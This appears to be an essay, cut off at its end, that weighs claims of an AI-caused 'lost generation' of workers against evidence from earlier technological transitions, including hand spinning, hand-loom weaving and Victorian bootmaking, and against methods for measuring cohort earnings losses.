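# Whether AI displacement causes lasting losses for a generation: evidence from earlier technological transitions

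## What a claim of a lost generation asserts

In writing about work, a "lost generation" means people who started their careers at a bad time and stayed worse off for much of their lives as a result. The phrase tends to come up in recessions, and the economist Till von Wachter (2020) recalls that newspapers and policymakers applied it to young workers in the slump of 2007–09. More recently, writers have used it about artificial intelligence, as in CIO Africa's *AI Risks Creating A Lost Generation Of Workers*. The fear is that AI takes over the simpler tasks employers used to give beginners, so that people who finish their education in these years miss the start of a career and never make up for it.

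AI chatbots came into wide use only after late 2022, so nobody can yet observe their effect over a whole working life. Spinning machines, automatic telephone exchanges and industrial robots also took over work that young people used to go into, and enough time has passed for historians and economists to find out what became of some of those people.

### Two current claims

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known forecast. In a May 2025 interview with Axios (*Behind the Curtain*), he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He did not say how long people shut out of those jobs would be worse off, or by how much.

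Amodei's position has since changed several times, according to *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained...* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In January 2026 he wrote of a possible lasting underclass of people without work or on very low pay. In May he suggested that automation might multiply what each worker produces, and in June he again warned that enduring job loss might be "an intrinsic property" of the technology. In January and June he described the possible effects as lasting but gave no number of years. Anthropic's economists have sketched three paths for the economy. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), AI matters about as much as the internet did in one of them, while the most extreme has no historical precedent. Earlier transitions are a reasonable guide to the internet-sized path but a poor guide to the most extreme one.

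In *The Solution to the AI Catch-22* (2026), Gene Sperling, a former White House economic adviser, and Josh Waldman make a claim about how long the harm lasts. The headline refers to "massive scarring", meaning damage to earnings or employment that outlasts the event that caused it. In the text, they write more cautiously that young people "may be" entering a shortage of entry-level jobs. They cite economists at the US Census Bureau who studied the tenth of college majors most exposed to AI, where exposure is a score for how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or is used for. After the release of ChatGPT, graduates in those majors became five percentage points less likely to find initial employment, and their initial earnings fell by 13%.

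Sperling and Waldman, however, base their case for lasting harm on people who graduated into the recessions of 1982 and 2007–09, some of whom earned less for 10 to 15 years. Their evidence on AI covers only the start of a career. Their remedy, more paid national service jobs for people in their twenties, would help in a weak job market whether or not AI had caused it.

### Four parts that can each be false

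To get from forecasts like these to a lost generation, four things have to hold:

1. Entry-level jobs disappear.
2. The technology is the cause.
3. The people shut out do worse elsewhere.
4. The loss lasts.

Someone who gives each part seven chances in ten, granted the ones before it, should give the whole claim about one in four.

Automating most of a job does not always remove it. Amodei's argument of May 2026 rests on the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that if AI makes legal services cheap, people buy more of them, and the demand for lawyers may rise. Amodei added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, which matters because new demand takes time to build. Even if demand for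 lawyers does rise, this may not help first-year associates, whose document review AI has taken over.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, sees no general damage so far. According to Lichtenberg, McCrory found that unemployment has not risen faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that Anthropic's model Claude automates. This finding is limited as evidence about beginners, because American statistics on unemployment by occupation classify jobless people by their last job and so omit graduates who have never had one. McCrory also notes that hiring of young workers in highly exposed roles has softened.

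Softer hiring can also have other causes. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, just as ChatGPT appeared. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, estimates that monetary policy may account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment through mid-2025. It found no evidence that monetary policy explains why hiring fell so fast at the most exposed employers. That leaves most of the fall unexplained by interest rates, but it does not show that AI caused it. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, concludes in *Class of 2026* that AI exposure does not appear to be driving the weak market for young graduates.

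The first two parts of the claim concern jobs, and the third concerns people. An occupation can disappear while everyone who would have entered it finds something as good. Much depends on what other work they can do, so *Graduating Into Disruption*, a study of college majors, separates majors that feed into a narrow set of exposed occupations from majors whose graduates have less exposed work to fall back on. A 13% fall in initial earnings suggests that the fallback work pays less at first. The fourth part concerns whether it still pays less when they are 35, and there are no data on this yet for AI. Sperling and Waldman offer a reason to expect that it will: beginners need experience to be worth hiring alongside AI, and they cannot get it if nobody hires them.

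### Measuring the loss to a whole cohort

A cohort is a set of people born, or entering work, in the same years. What happens to a cohort is easily confused with what happens to incumbents, the workers already in an occupation when a new technology arrives. Displacement occurs when a machine or program takes over an incumbent's tasks and the incumbent loses the job as a result. Lost entry is a fall in hiring that keeps newcomers out of an occupation without anyone being dismissed. Tucker finds that the fall in early-career employment in exposed industries comes mainly from reduced hiring, so it is mostly a case of lost entry. Lost entry is hard to study because nobody can identify the people who would otherwise have entered an occupation, such as the 23-year-olds who would have become paralegals.

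Cohort loss is the shortfall in everybody's earnings, including the earnings of people whom the technology helped or never touched. Let $Y^*_t$ be what the whole cohort would have earned in year $t$ of its working life without the technology (the counterfactual), $Y_t$ what it does earn, $T$ the number of working years and $r$ the discount rate, which makes a pound lost later count for less. Then

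$$L = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} (Y^*_t - Y_t)/(1+r)^t}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} Y^*_t/(1+r)^t}$$

In words, this is the discounted sum of the cohort's losses, divided by the discounted total it would otherwise have had. Researchers can observe $Y_t$ but have to estimate $Y^*_t$, and most disputes in this field are about how to estimate it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an occupation that would have employed 10% of a cohort vanishes. The people diverted from it find other work, earn 15% less than they would have for the first 10 of their 40 working years, and then catch up. Suppose also that everyone in the cohort would otherwise have earned the same constant salary, and ignore discounting. Those diverted lose 15% × 10/40, or 3.75% of lifetime earnings, which is eighteen months' pay. The cohort as a whole loses a tenth of that share, 0.375%, or about eight weeks' pay per member. Few people would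 call that a lost generation, although the loss is serious for the one person in ten who was diverted. The table shows the losses under other assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Loss to those diverted | Loss to the cohort |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.75% | 0.375% |
| They earn 30% less instead of 15% | 7.5% | 0.75% |
| The gap lasts all 40 years | 15% | 1.5% |
| Half the cohort would have taken the vanished work | 3.75% | 1.875% |
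| Half the cohort, and the gap lasts all 40 years | 15% | 7.5% |
| The other 90% also earn 2% less for 10 years | 3.75% | 0.825% |
| The other 90% earn 1% more for 40 years | 3.75% | a gain of 0.525% |

There is no agreed threshold for calling a loss generational, but the word seems fair at 7.5% of lifetime earnings, which is three years' pay for the average member of the cohort. A loss that large has to be both widespread and lasting. If the damage is confined to a group that earns a tenth of the cohort's income, the cohort cannot lose more than 10%, even if nobody in that group ever works again. Amodei originally forecast widespread damage but did not say how long it would last. Sperling and Waldman do give a duration, which they take from recessions.

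The last two rows of the table concern people who never wanted the jobs that disappeared. If the 10% of the cohort who were diverted from those jobs crowd into other occupations and lower wages there, small losses to the other 90% can add up to more than the large losses to the 10%. Cheaper goods and better-paid new work have the opposite effect, and a rise of less than half a percent in everyone else's lifetime earnings would cancel the loss in the first row.

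The basic example assumes flat earnings and no discounting, but these assumptions matter less than breadth and duration. A discount rate of 3% raises the cohort's loss in that example to about 0.55%, because the bad years come first. If pay would have grown by 2% a year, the loss in the basic example falls to about 0.27%, because people earn least when they are young.

A temporary delay is different from scarring, but the loss it causes is not always smaller. A person who starts work a year late, and from then on earns what they would have earned at each age, loses one year of earnings in forty, or 2.5%. If an entire cohort did this, $L$ would be 2.5%, far more than in the basic example, even though nobody was scarred. The formula measures the size of a loss, so to find out whether the loss lasts, one has to track the earnings gap year by year.

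### Age, calendar year and cohort

Following the gap over time is difficult because, as demographers have long known, the effects of age, calendar year and birth year are hard to separate. Suppose 24-year-olds earn less in 2026 than 24-year-olds did in 2019. 2026 may be a bad year for everyone, or this cohort may be in trouble. Comparing them with 34-year-olds in 2026 does not settle the question, because 24-year-olds normally earn less than 34-year-olds. Birth year equals calendar year minus age, so none of the three can change while the other two stay fixed.

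*Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) shows that a model's predictions do not change if the same number is added to the yearly slopes of the age and cohort effects and subtracted from the slope of the calendar-year effect. For example, suppose pay rises by 2% with each year of age and by 1% with each calendar year, and cohorts do not differ. Wages would be exactly the same if pay rose by 1% with age and 2% with calendar time, and each cohort were 1% worse off than the one born a year earlier. More data of this kind therefore cannot show whether there has been a steady generational decline or none at all. *Methodological insights in Bayesian Age-Period-Cohort analysis* (2025) describes the usual solution, which is to impose a constraint, such as setting certain effects to zero, and justify it from theory.

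The difficulty applies to straight-line trends but not to bends or breaks, so researchers can detect a sudden drop below the earlier trend among cohorts that entered work after a certain year. A few years of data still leave room for doubt, because a bad year that hits only beginners looks the same as lasting harm to their cohort until they grow older.

### Difference-in-differences, and why a gap is not a loss

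Most modern studies of technology and work estimate the counterfactual by comparing groups. The standard method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in a group that the technology affected and subtracts the change over the same period in a group that it did not affect. The textbook case, which *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) retells in an appendix, is David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study of the minimum wage. New Jersey raised its minimum from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in April 1992. Card and Krueger compared the change in fast-food employment there between February and November with the change in neighbouring Pennsylvania. They used the change in Pennsylvania to estimate what would have happened in New Jersey without the rise.

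This comparison works if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, an assumption known as parallel trends. The groups may start at different levels. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) explains that the assumption can fail because the comparison group is made up of different people, who may change at a different pace or face different shocks. For example, a rise in interest rates may hit software companies much harder than nursing homes, which could distort a comparison between young programmers and young care workers.

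A second problem, even when trends are parallel, is that comparing occupations exposed to AI with unexposed ones measures the relative change in employment, not the total change. If each group starts with 1,000 young workers and exposed employment falls to 850 while unexposed employment stays at 1,000, the estimate is a relative fall equal to 15% of initial employment, and 150 jobs have been lost. The estimate is the same if exposed employment stays at 1,000 and unexposed employment grows to 1,150, though no jobs have been lost. It is also the same if 75 people who would have entered exposed occupations enter unexposed ones instead, leaving 925 and 1,075, though total employment is unchanged. If AI cut employment in both groups by a fifth, the estimate would be zero.

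In updated figures from the payroll study *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), the employment gap for workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI stood at 19% in June 2026. As 冷眸 (2026) warns Chinese readers in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, this does not mean that AI cost 19% of young people their jobs.

The case of the 75 who moved is the hardest for research on lost generations, because people shut out of one occupation nearly always move to another. *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) shows that when a treatment also affects the comparison group, the usual estimate includes that spillover. This tends to exaggerate employment losses, since each person who moves is counted once as a loss in the old occupation and again as growth in the comparison group. It can also hide part of the wage loss. If newcomers lower pay in the comparison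 occupations, the wage gap narrows even though everyone earns less. *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (2025) reviews how researchers handle the problem. Some look for a comparison group far enough away to avoid the spillover. Others determine the direction of the bias and treat their estimate as a lower bound.

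## Written records of British hand spinners and hand-loom weavers

Machines first took over a large share of people's work in Britain from the 1760s, when nobody was collecting the data that a difference-in-differences study needs. Britain had no national unemployment statistics, and the census did not record individuals' occupations until 1841. Most of the surviving evidence is prose: travellers' books, county surveys of farming, and parishes' answers to a government questionnaire. *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, by the Cambridge historian Benjamin Schneider, summarises evidence from more than 200 such sources about the women who spun yarn by hand. His full study appeared in the journal *Past & Present* in 2026.

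A hand spinner used a wheel to twist fibres of wool, cotton or flax into yarn. Nearly all spinners were women and children, who worked at home and were paid by the amount they produced. Many stopped spinning at harvest and resumed in winter, when farms had little work for women. Three machines of the 1760s and 1770s ended this trade. The spinning jenny let one worker spin several yarns at once, the water frame replaced muscle with water power, and the mule made finer yarn. By 1830 a worker could produce more than a hundred times as much yarn as in 1760. Machines took over cotton spinning first, and wool and flax later.

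### How many people spun

Schneider estimates that spinning employed about 700,000 people around 1770, or 8% of the British population, which probably made it the largest source of work outside farming. Nobody counted spinners at the time, so historians have to estimate their number from the amount of yarn spun. In *Stranded Spinsters* (2018), Humphries and Schneider compare the supply of fibre with the amount one spinner could process, and estimate that Britain may have needed more than 500,000 full-time spinners by 1750. Many spinners worked only part of the year, so the number of people who spun must have been higher.

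Other estimates are higher than Schneider's 8%. The historian Craig Muldrew suggested 10% for England. In an earlier version of Schneider's study, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), the figure was up to 20% of women and children, who made up well over half the population.

Spinning paid badly, so its share of income was smaller than its share of workers. Suppose, with invented figures, that half the population worked for pay, that a spinner earned a third of the average, and that women and girls earned a quarter of all pay. Spinners would then have been 16% of workers and earned about 5% of all pay. If none of them had ever found other work, the direct loss would have been at most 5% of the whole population's pay, but about a fifth of the pay of women and girls.

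### Work for women in 1770, 1797 and 1834

Schneider relies most on three surveys. The farming writer Arthur Young toured England three times around 1770 and published what he and his correspondents observed. Women could find work almost everywhere, and Young reported spinning in more than half of the places for which he gave information. Frederick Eden covered fewer places in his three-volume study of the poor, published in 1797, and mentioned only a handful where there was little work or only seasonal work.

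The third survey came in 1834, when a royal commission was investigating the Poor Law, the system under which parishes supported their poor. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 34% reported little or irregular work for women and 14% reported none. Work was seasonal in 19% of parishes, some of which were also among the 34%. Depending on the overlap, between 48% and 67% of parishes reported some kind of shortage.

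Because the three surveys cover different places, Schneider also matched locations that appear in both Young's books and the 1834 replies. Around 1770, women had work in all of them, though in one it was scarce or irregular, and more than 40% had spinning. By 1834, none reported any spinning, half reported little or irregular work for women, and more than 20% reported seasonal work.

The matching rules out the possibility that the commissioners heard from poorer places than Young had visited. But a shortage of work was still easier to miss in 1770, because Young wrote down the work he came across, whereas the commissioners asked parishes directly whether women had any. Some parishes did, however, name the disappearance of spinning as the cause in their 1834 replies, although the commissioners had not asked about it.

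By 1797, machines had been spinning cotton for about two decades, but Eden still found few places short of work in his survey. Schneider's 2023 paper dates the first effects to the 1780s, but widespread shortage of work seems to have come after Eden wrote, as wool and flax spinning also moved into factories. The effects lasted until at least the mid-1830s. We don't know when women's work recovered, because the evidence stops when the commission sent out its questions.

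### Why factory jobs did not make up the loss

Schneider estimates how many people needed other work by subtracting the new jobs from the old ones. In the 1851 census, the factory jobs that the machines had directly created employed less than 1% of the population, and men and boys held more than half of them. Women and girls in these jobs therefore made up less than 0.5% of the population, compared with the 8% who had once spun. The difference of about 7.5% would have been roughly 650,000 people in 1770.

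This is a gap in the amount of work available to women, not a count of people who lost their jobs. The two dates are 81 years apart, the population more than doubled between them, and the women spinning in 1770 were no longer looking for work by 1851. Schneider also accepts that some of those who needed other work found it outside the textile factories.

The share of factory jobs held by women has little effect on the result. Joyce Burnette, an economic historian, reports that 57% of workers were female in a sample of factories, mostly textile mills, from 1833. But even if women and girls had held every factory job in Schneider's calculation, a gap of 7% would have remained. The choice of which jobs to count as replacements matters more. The 1851 figures that Burnette reproduces show 635,000 women and girls in textile work of every kind, or about 3% of the population. Counting all of them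 would cut the gap to about 5%, but it would overstate the number of replacement jobs, because women already did other textile work in 1770.

Humphries and Schneider describe four mismatches between hand spinning and factory work. The factories needed far fewer workers to make the same amount of yarn, and demand for yarn did not grow fast enough in the short run to replace the lost jobs. Women had spun throughout Britain, including many in East Anglia and the West Country, but the early mills stood beside rivers in the Peak District and south-west Lancashire. Families could not easily move there, since mill owners wanted women and children but had few jobs for men, and many took on parish orphans instead. Later, steam power allowed owners to build in towns, which concentrated the work in a few factory districts.

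The fourth mismatch was in skill. Mule spinning needed more strength than spinning on a wheel, and male mule spinners fought to keep women out of the trade. In Glasgow, according to Burnette, they attacked women who did the work and the employers who hired them.

Age was another barrier. Of the female factory workers in the 1833 returns, 16% were under 13, 51% were between 13 and 20, and 33% were 21 or older. The mills created jobs for beginners, and Humphries and Schneider estimate that in the 1790s these jobs probably paid about twice what hand spinning had paid on average over the century. For girls of this generation, the effect of the machines depended heavily on where they grew up. A 14-year-old in Lancashire could earn more than her mother had by hand spinning, though in worse conditions and with less control over her time, while a girl of the same age in rural Suffolk could find neither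 mill work nor hand spinning.

### Other reasons why women lacked work

Women were also losing work other than spinning. When landowners enclosed common land, mostly in the first two decades of the nineteenth century, labourers' wives lost the right to keep animals on it. Burnette notes that a careful woman with a cow on the common might earn as much in a year as her husband did in wages. Men with scythes also replaced women with sickles at harvest, and farms in the east turned increasingly to grain, which provided less work for women than livestock did.

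Farm accounts show that women's share of the days worked by labourers changed unevenly. At the Oakes, a farm in Derbyshire, it fell from 17% in 1772–75 to 6% in 1831–45. At Dunster Castle Farm in Somerset, it rose from 27% in the 1770s to 42% in 1794–95, then fell to 26% by the late 1830s.

Historians disagree about the national trend. A review in History in Focus describes two older accounts. K. D. M. Snell argued that women's farm work declined and became more seasonal from the late eighteenth century. Ivy Pinchbeck argued that women's day labour grew during the wars with France, shrank in the depression that followed and grew again after 1834. Nicola Verdon tested both accounts and concluded that Snell's fits the corn-growing region he studied. Women elsewhere may have fared much better. *Changing patterns of female employment in rural England, c. 1790-1890* (Verdon, 1999) found continuity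 "and perhaps a rise" in women's work and earnings opportunities between about 1790 and 1840.

Verdon's finding is hard to reconcile with a general collapse of rural women's work. If Pinchbeck's account is right, Eden wrote when farms were hiring more women than usual, and the parishes answered the commission when farms were hiring fewer. Some of the contrast between the 1797 and 1834 surveys would then reflect the state of farming.

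The seasonal pattern, however, supports Schneider. Enclosure reduced women's work all year, and the scythe reduced it at harvest. The end of spinning took away the work women did when farms had none for them, leaving them idle for part of the year, as many parishes reported.

Population growth must have played some part too. Britain had nearly twice as many people in 1831 as in 1770, and more women were competing for whatever farm work remained. But population growth cannot explain why spinning vanished, since more people need more cloth. Poor relief is also unlikely to be a root cause. The parishes reported a lack of work rather than a lack of women willing to do it, and Humphries and Schneider say that people at the time widely saw the loss of spinning as one reason relief spending had soared. Relief may have prolonged the shortage by encouraging families to stay in parishes with no work.

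In a few places women found other work to replace spinning. Burnette describes lace-making, which in late eighteenth-century Bedford paid 6 shillings a week, about 50 percent more than farm work, and straw-plaiting for hats, which paid 4 to 6 shillings. Lace-making declined after the invention of a lace machine in 1809, so a woman who had moved from spinning to lace-making in 1800 could lose her livelihood to a machine a second time. Straw-plaiting declined after trade with the Continent became freer in the 1820s.

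Machines undoubtedly ended hand spinning, but it is less certain how much of the 1834 shortage they caused. The comparison tracks matched places before and after mechanization. Because women spun almost everywhere, there are few similar farming parishes without spinning to serve as a comparison group.

### Places and people

All three surveys describe places, so a parish could report that its women had no winter work without anyone knowing what had become of the spinners who moved away. The replies overstate the harm to the spinners if those who left did well, and understate it if they ended up destitute in a town.

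The surveys also leave out ages. A woman who was spinning at 20 when Young passed through would have been 84 in 1834, so the women the parishes described were mostly much younger. Some had spun for a living and been displaced, while others grew up after the work had gone and so experienced lost entry. The replies do not separate the two groups. Nor do they show whether the same women lacked work for decades, which would be scarring, or whether each new cohort was short of work for some years before finding something else. The latter pattern could produce the same parish reports without any woman suffering for most of her life.

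Schneider's 2023 paper concludes that the loss of hand spinning probably affected family incomes unequally, depending on who lived in the household and what other work was nearby. For example, a widow who supported herself by spinning had far more to lose than a farmer's daughter who spun on winter evenings.

### Hand-loom weavers

Weavers, most of them men, made cloth from the spinners' yarn, and the spinning machines at first made them better off. As factory spinning expanded in the 1780s, yarn became cheap, and turning it into cloth took many more hand-loom weavers. Their earnings rose in what became known as their golden age. In *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* (2016), the economic historian Robert Allen argues that this prosperity helped to end the golden age.

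High earnings then made it more profitable to replace the weavers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a power loom costs 12 shillings a week to run and does the work of one weaver. A mill owner would save money by using it if weavers earned 20 shillings a week, but not if they earned 8. Allen models the costs of hand and power weaving, and argues that the golden age let mills bring in looms that were less efficient, and so cheaper to develop, than those they could otherwise have used. As power looms spread, the price of cloth fell, the weavers' skills lost their value, and poverty and unemployment followed.

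According to the Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’*, a hand-loom weaver could earn up to 23 shillings a week at the start of the nineteenth century. By 1826, when weavers in east Lancashire rose in protest, they were working long hours for very little pay. The power loom was only part of the reason, because weavers' wages had already been in relative decline for decades, while early power looms worked poorly and became common only by the 1830s. The cotton trade was also in a deep slump between 1825 and 1827.

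Weaving may have become overcrowded too. Burnette finds that women seem to have moved into weaving, both at hand looms and in factories, as they left spinning. If so, the spinning machines also lowered weavers' pay.

A good start also did not guarantee weavers a good career. A boy who took up the loom at 15 in 1795 entered a thriving trade, but by 1826 he was 46 and his skill was losing its value. Weavers who started when beginners' pay was highest may have had the lowest lifetime earnings.

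Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, call the transition "by and large a one-generation affair", citing a 1989 study by John Lyons. They add that the children of displaced weavers could work in cotton mills or become engineers and telegraph operators. These examples show that other jobs existed, but not how many weavers' children got them or what they were paid. Britain also had no commercial telegraph line until the end of the 1830s, so a weaver's son who was 15 in 1826 could not have started his career in a telegraph office.

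### The dispute over technological unemployment

Technological unemployment occurs when machines replace labour faster than other work appears. Historians have argued for a century about whether the Industrial Revolution caused much of it. Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, trace the argument back to J. H. Clapham, who wrote in 1926 that other rural work had replaced spinning and that only some widows and others who lived by it had suffered severely. Clapham gave no evidence. J. L. and Barbara Hammond had already argued in 1920 that losing a job could do real injury even if the loss looks temporary in hindsight. By 1961 Max Hartwell, an optimist about living standards, conceded that there had been "pockets of underemployment". In the 1980s Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson dismissed the idea that unemployment had seriously reduced living standards, but their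 influential work concentrated on men.

Joel Mokyr, a Nobel laureate in economics, is the best-known sceptic today. In *Creative Destruction or Destructive Creation?* (2020), he calls the Industrial Revolution "the mother of all creative destruction". Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth accept that the Industrial Revolution caused weavers and other domestic workers considerable distress, but deny that machines caused unemployment on a large scale.

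They give several reasons. The Luddites, who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, had many grievances. Those in Nottingham cared more about low wages and working practices than about mechanisation as such, though wool-croppers in Yorkshire clearly did want to slow it down. Factory workers complained of long hours, which would be odd if work had been scarce. Machines could do only a limited range of tasks, and they created a need for mechanics, supervisors and accountants. New products also gave rise to new industries.

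Schneider replies that the sceptics have overlooked the largest case, and that historians underestimated women's losses because women combined several kinds of paid work and left fewer records than men. The reply is strong because most of the sceptics' evidence concerns other people. Workers in a Manchester mill could have worked long hours while people in a Suffolk village were idle in winter. The Luddites' motives are weak evidence about spinners, whose trade was already well into its decline by the time of the Luddite risings, and crowds had attacked spinning machines in the 1770s.

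The evidence fits poorly with some scholars' suggestion that women gave up paid work because they preferred to keep house. That preference could explain a fall in the number of women working, but parishes reported that there was no work to be had. Spinning also disappeared before men's earnings had risen much, as Humphries and Schneider (2021) point out in *Gender Equality, Growth, and How a Technological Trap Destroyed Female Work*. Mokyr and colleagues themselves cite an estimate that real wages hardly grew before 1815 and were less than 30% above their 1780s level in the mid-1850s, so few labourers' families could have afforded to give up a second income. According to Burnette, farmers' wives seem to have withdrawn from farm work because they had grown richer, and poor women because their opportunities had gone.

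Part of the disagreement is over what "technological unemployment" means. Küsters and Schneider (2025), in *What is Technological Unemployment?*, examined all 153 articles in twelve leading economics journals that mention the term and found that most define it briefly and imprecisely. Some economists mean a rise in the overall unemployment rate, while others mean a loss of work in one occupation. Some include temporary losses and others do not. The same facts can therefore support either side. Hand spinners are a clear case of technological unemployment if losses in one occupation count, but no figures exist to show whether the national unemployment rate rose.

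Mokyr and colleagues find a one-generation affair reassuring because the damage did not become permanent, but a loss that lasts one generation is what people mean by a lost generation. The weavers' case also differs in who bore the loss from current forecasts about AI, which concern young people. If older weavers stayed poor while their children found other trades, incumbents lost more than entrants did.

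Hand spinning declined over half a century, from the 1780s to the 1830s, so girls born well after the first machines grew up in parishes with little work for them. Humphries and Schneider (2021) argue that the loss also changed families, by making wives depend on husbands who could not yet earn enough to support them. They believe this arrangement outlasted the shortage of work and became the male-breadwinner family of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Schneider adds that women's paid employment did not return to pre-industrial levels until the 1980s, and that the end of spinning was probably an important reason. The end of spinning may well have started the decline, but other things also affected women's work over the next 150 years, including schooling for their children, the growth of domestic service and rules that barred married women from many jobs.

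## Census counts by age for bootmakers and horse-team drivers

The surveys that record the end of hand spinning describe places but don't give workers' ages. From the mid-nineteenth century, however, British and American censuses recorded the age and occupation of nearly everyone counted, so historians can tell whether a shrinking trade lost its existing workers or stopped gaining new ones. The economic historian Hillary Vipond has used census records to study English bootmakers. The economists Costas Cavounidis, Qingyuan Chai, Kevin Lang and Raghav Malhotra have done the same for American teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons. In both trades, the decline was sharpest among the young.

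### English bootmakers, 1851–1911

England had about 220,000 bootmakers in 1851, roughly one worker in thirty, and about 213,000 in 1911. These figures come from the newsletter Platypus Economics, which describes Vipond's conference presentation of her paper. The totals alone don't show how the trade changed over those sixty years.

Machines transformed bootmaking after manufacturers adapted the sewing machine to heavy boot leather in the late 1850s. A worker using the new methods could produce more than four times as much as one working by hand. Organised workers kept the machine out of England in 1855 (Vipond 2020, *Technological Unemployment in Victorian Britain*), but employers were using it by 1858. The total number of jobs held up because boots became cheaper and people bought more of them.

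To see the change, Vipond needed finer categories than the census's own. The clerks who processed the 1851 returns sorted hundreds of thousands of different written answers into about 800 industries. Most later researchers have used those industries, which class both a hand sewer and a factory machinist as bootmakers. Vipond (2022), in *Granular Occupational Data in 19th Century Britain*, instead uses the original wording, which the digitised records keep, to separate about 15,000 kinds of work. "Cordwainer", the old name for a shoemaker, is one category, "boot and shoe binder", someone who sewed the upper part of the boot by hand, is another, and "boot & shoe rivetter" is a third. For each industry she keeps enough categories to cover at least 95% of the people in it.

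She has now applied this method to more than 170 million individual records from the censuses of 1851 to 1911. According to the resulting paper's abstract, reproduced in the economics blog Marginal Revolution's post *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain*, 152,000 artisanal jobs in bootmaking disappeared and 144,000 new jobs emerged.

These numbers depend on how people described their work, which some householders did in detail and others in a single word. A man who wrote "bootmaker" in both 1861 and 1881 could have moved from a workshop to a factory in between, and one who stopped writing "cordwainer" could have kept doing the same work under a newer name. Such errors are unlikely to account for a change of 152,000, but they make the exact figure less certain.

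### Why Vipond concludes that few bootmakers lost their jobs

The number of jobs lost does not show whether anyone was dismissed, and Vipond's interpretation has changed. Her preliminary results in 2020 suggested that about 30,000 women in the trade had suffered technological unemployment and that machines had displaced 110,000 men. Her later paper concludes that existing workers were rarely displaced and that the decline came from young men no longer entering the artisanal trade. Her LSE profile describes the finding as "a collapse in the entry rates of young workers".

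Counts by age show whether a trade shrank because workers left it or because fewer young men entered it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a county had 1,000 bootmakers aged 25 to 34 in 1851. By 1861 the survivors would be 35 to 44. If 900 men of that age were still bootmakers, deaths alone could explain most of the difference, and few can have lost their trade. If only 500 remained, many must have left or been forced out. Suppose also that the number of bootmakers aged 15 to 24 fell from 1,000 to 200 over the same decade. The trade would then be shrinking because fewer young men entered it, even if every older man stayed until he died. Vipond finds that bootmaking shrank mainly through this fall in entry.

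The slow pace of the change makes the finding plausible. A loss of 152,000 jobs over 60 years averages about 2,500 a year, a little over 1% of the 1851 workforce. If people stayed in the trade for 40 years, about 2.5% would have retired or died each year. The old occupations could therefore have shrunk at that pace without dismissals if about half of those who left were not replaced. Losses may have been faster than average in some decades and some jobs, particularly among binders, whose numbers dropped steeply once the sewing machine arrived. Vipond told Platypus Economics that the slow pace was a large part of why older workers came through, and that AI could be much harder on them if it moves faster. An occupation that lost half its jobs in five years would shrink far faster than its workers retire.

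The British census also did not record earnings, so it can't show whether people who stayed in an occupation could still make a living from it. A bootmaker listed in four consecutive censuses might have been prosperous in the first and living on cheap repairs by the last. A study of hand-loom weavers that counted only job titles would have missed most of the harm they suffered.

### Where the new jobs were, and who took them

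Artisanal bootmakers had worked almost everywhere in England, and they lost jobs almost everywhere when their way of working ended. The new jobs were in factories and large firms, and nearly half were in Northamptonshire and Leicestershire. Some were for machinists, riveters and operators, and others were for the foremen, managers, clerks and accountants that larger businesses needed.

Platypus Economics reports that the generation that stopped entering the old occupations increasingly went into the new ones. Young workers therefore fared much better in the bootmaking transition than in hand spinning. Nationally, the gain of 144,000 jobs nearly matched the loss of 152,000, but the losses were spread over the whole country while half the gains were in two counties. Most places were left with many fewer openings than before, and young people there had to move or find work outside bootmaking.

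Women's experience is harder to judge. Sewing machinists, mostly women, did by machine what binders had done by hand. Nearly every county lost about 90% of its binders, while the machinists' jobs were heavily concentrated in the two boot-making counties. A married binder in Cornwall could hardly move to Northampton on her own. In 2020 Vipond listed as open questions whether women moved as readily as men and whether age and marriage made a difference, and her later conclusion about young men staying out of the trade does not answer them.

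### The obsolescence rent

A boy in 1880 might have stayed out of bootmaking because no master would take him on, or because he expected the trade to decline and turned down a place. *Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2023) models the second possibility, in which people avoid an occupation because they expect a machine to ruin it at some uncertain date.

Take a career that lasts two periods. A safe job pays 100 in each. A threatened job will disappear in the second period with probability 0.3, and anyone caught in it will then earn only 70. Let $w$ be what the threatened job pays per period while it exists. Ignoring discounting, and assuming that people care only about expected pay, a young entrant is indifferent between the two jobs when

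$$w + 0.7w + 0.3 \times 70 = 200$$

so that $w = 179/1.7$, or about 105.3. A worker with only one period left, who already knows that the machine has not yet come, runs no such risk and needs only 100. The extra 5.3 is the obsolescence rent, the premium that an occupation has to pay the young to make up for the danger that their skills will become worthless.

The rent rises as the fallback gets worse. If workers still in the threatened job when the machine arrived earned 40 instead of 70, the young would need about 110.6 to enter, rather than 105.3. Employers pay the rent because too few people would take the job for less, so the occupation shrinks while its wages rise. Older workers also receive 105.3, although they would have accepted 100, and some move in from other jobs to get it. With fewer young people entering and older workers moving in, the workforce ages before the machine has replaced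 anyone.

In the full model, people also differ in how much they dislike the work, and each has some chance of being able to change jobs in the second period. The occupation ages only if some people can change jobs and others can't, as is the case in most real occupations. If everybody could change freely, nobody would get stuck and there would be no rent, while if nobody could change, older outsiders couldn't enter. When the machine does arrive, wages at first drop below their eventual lower level, because the occupation still holds people who entered in better times.

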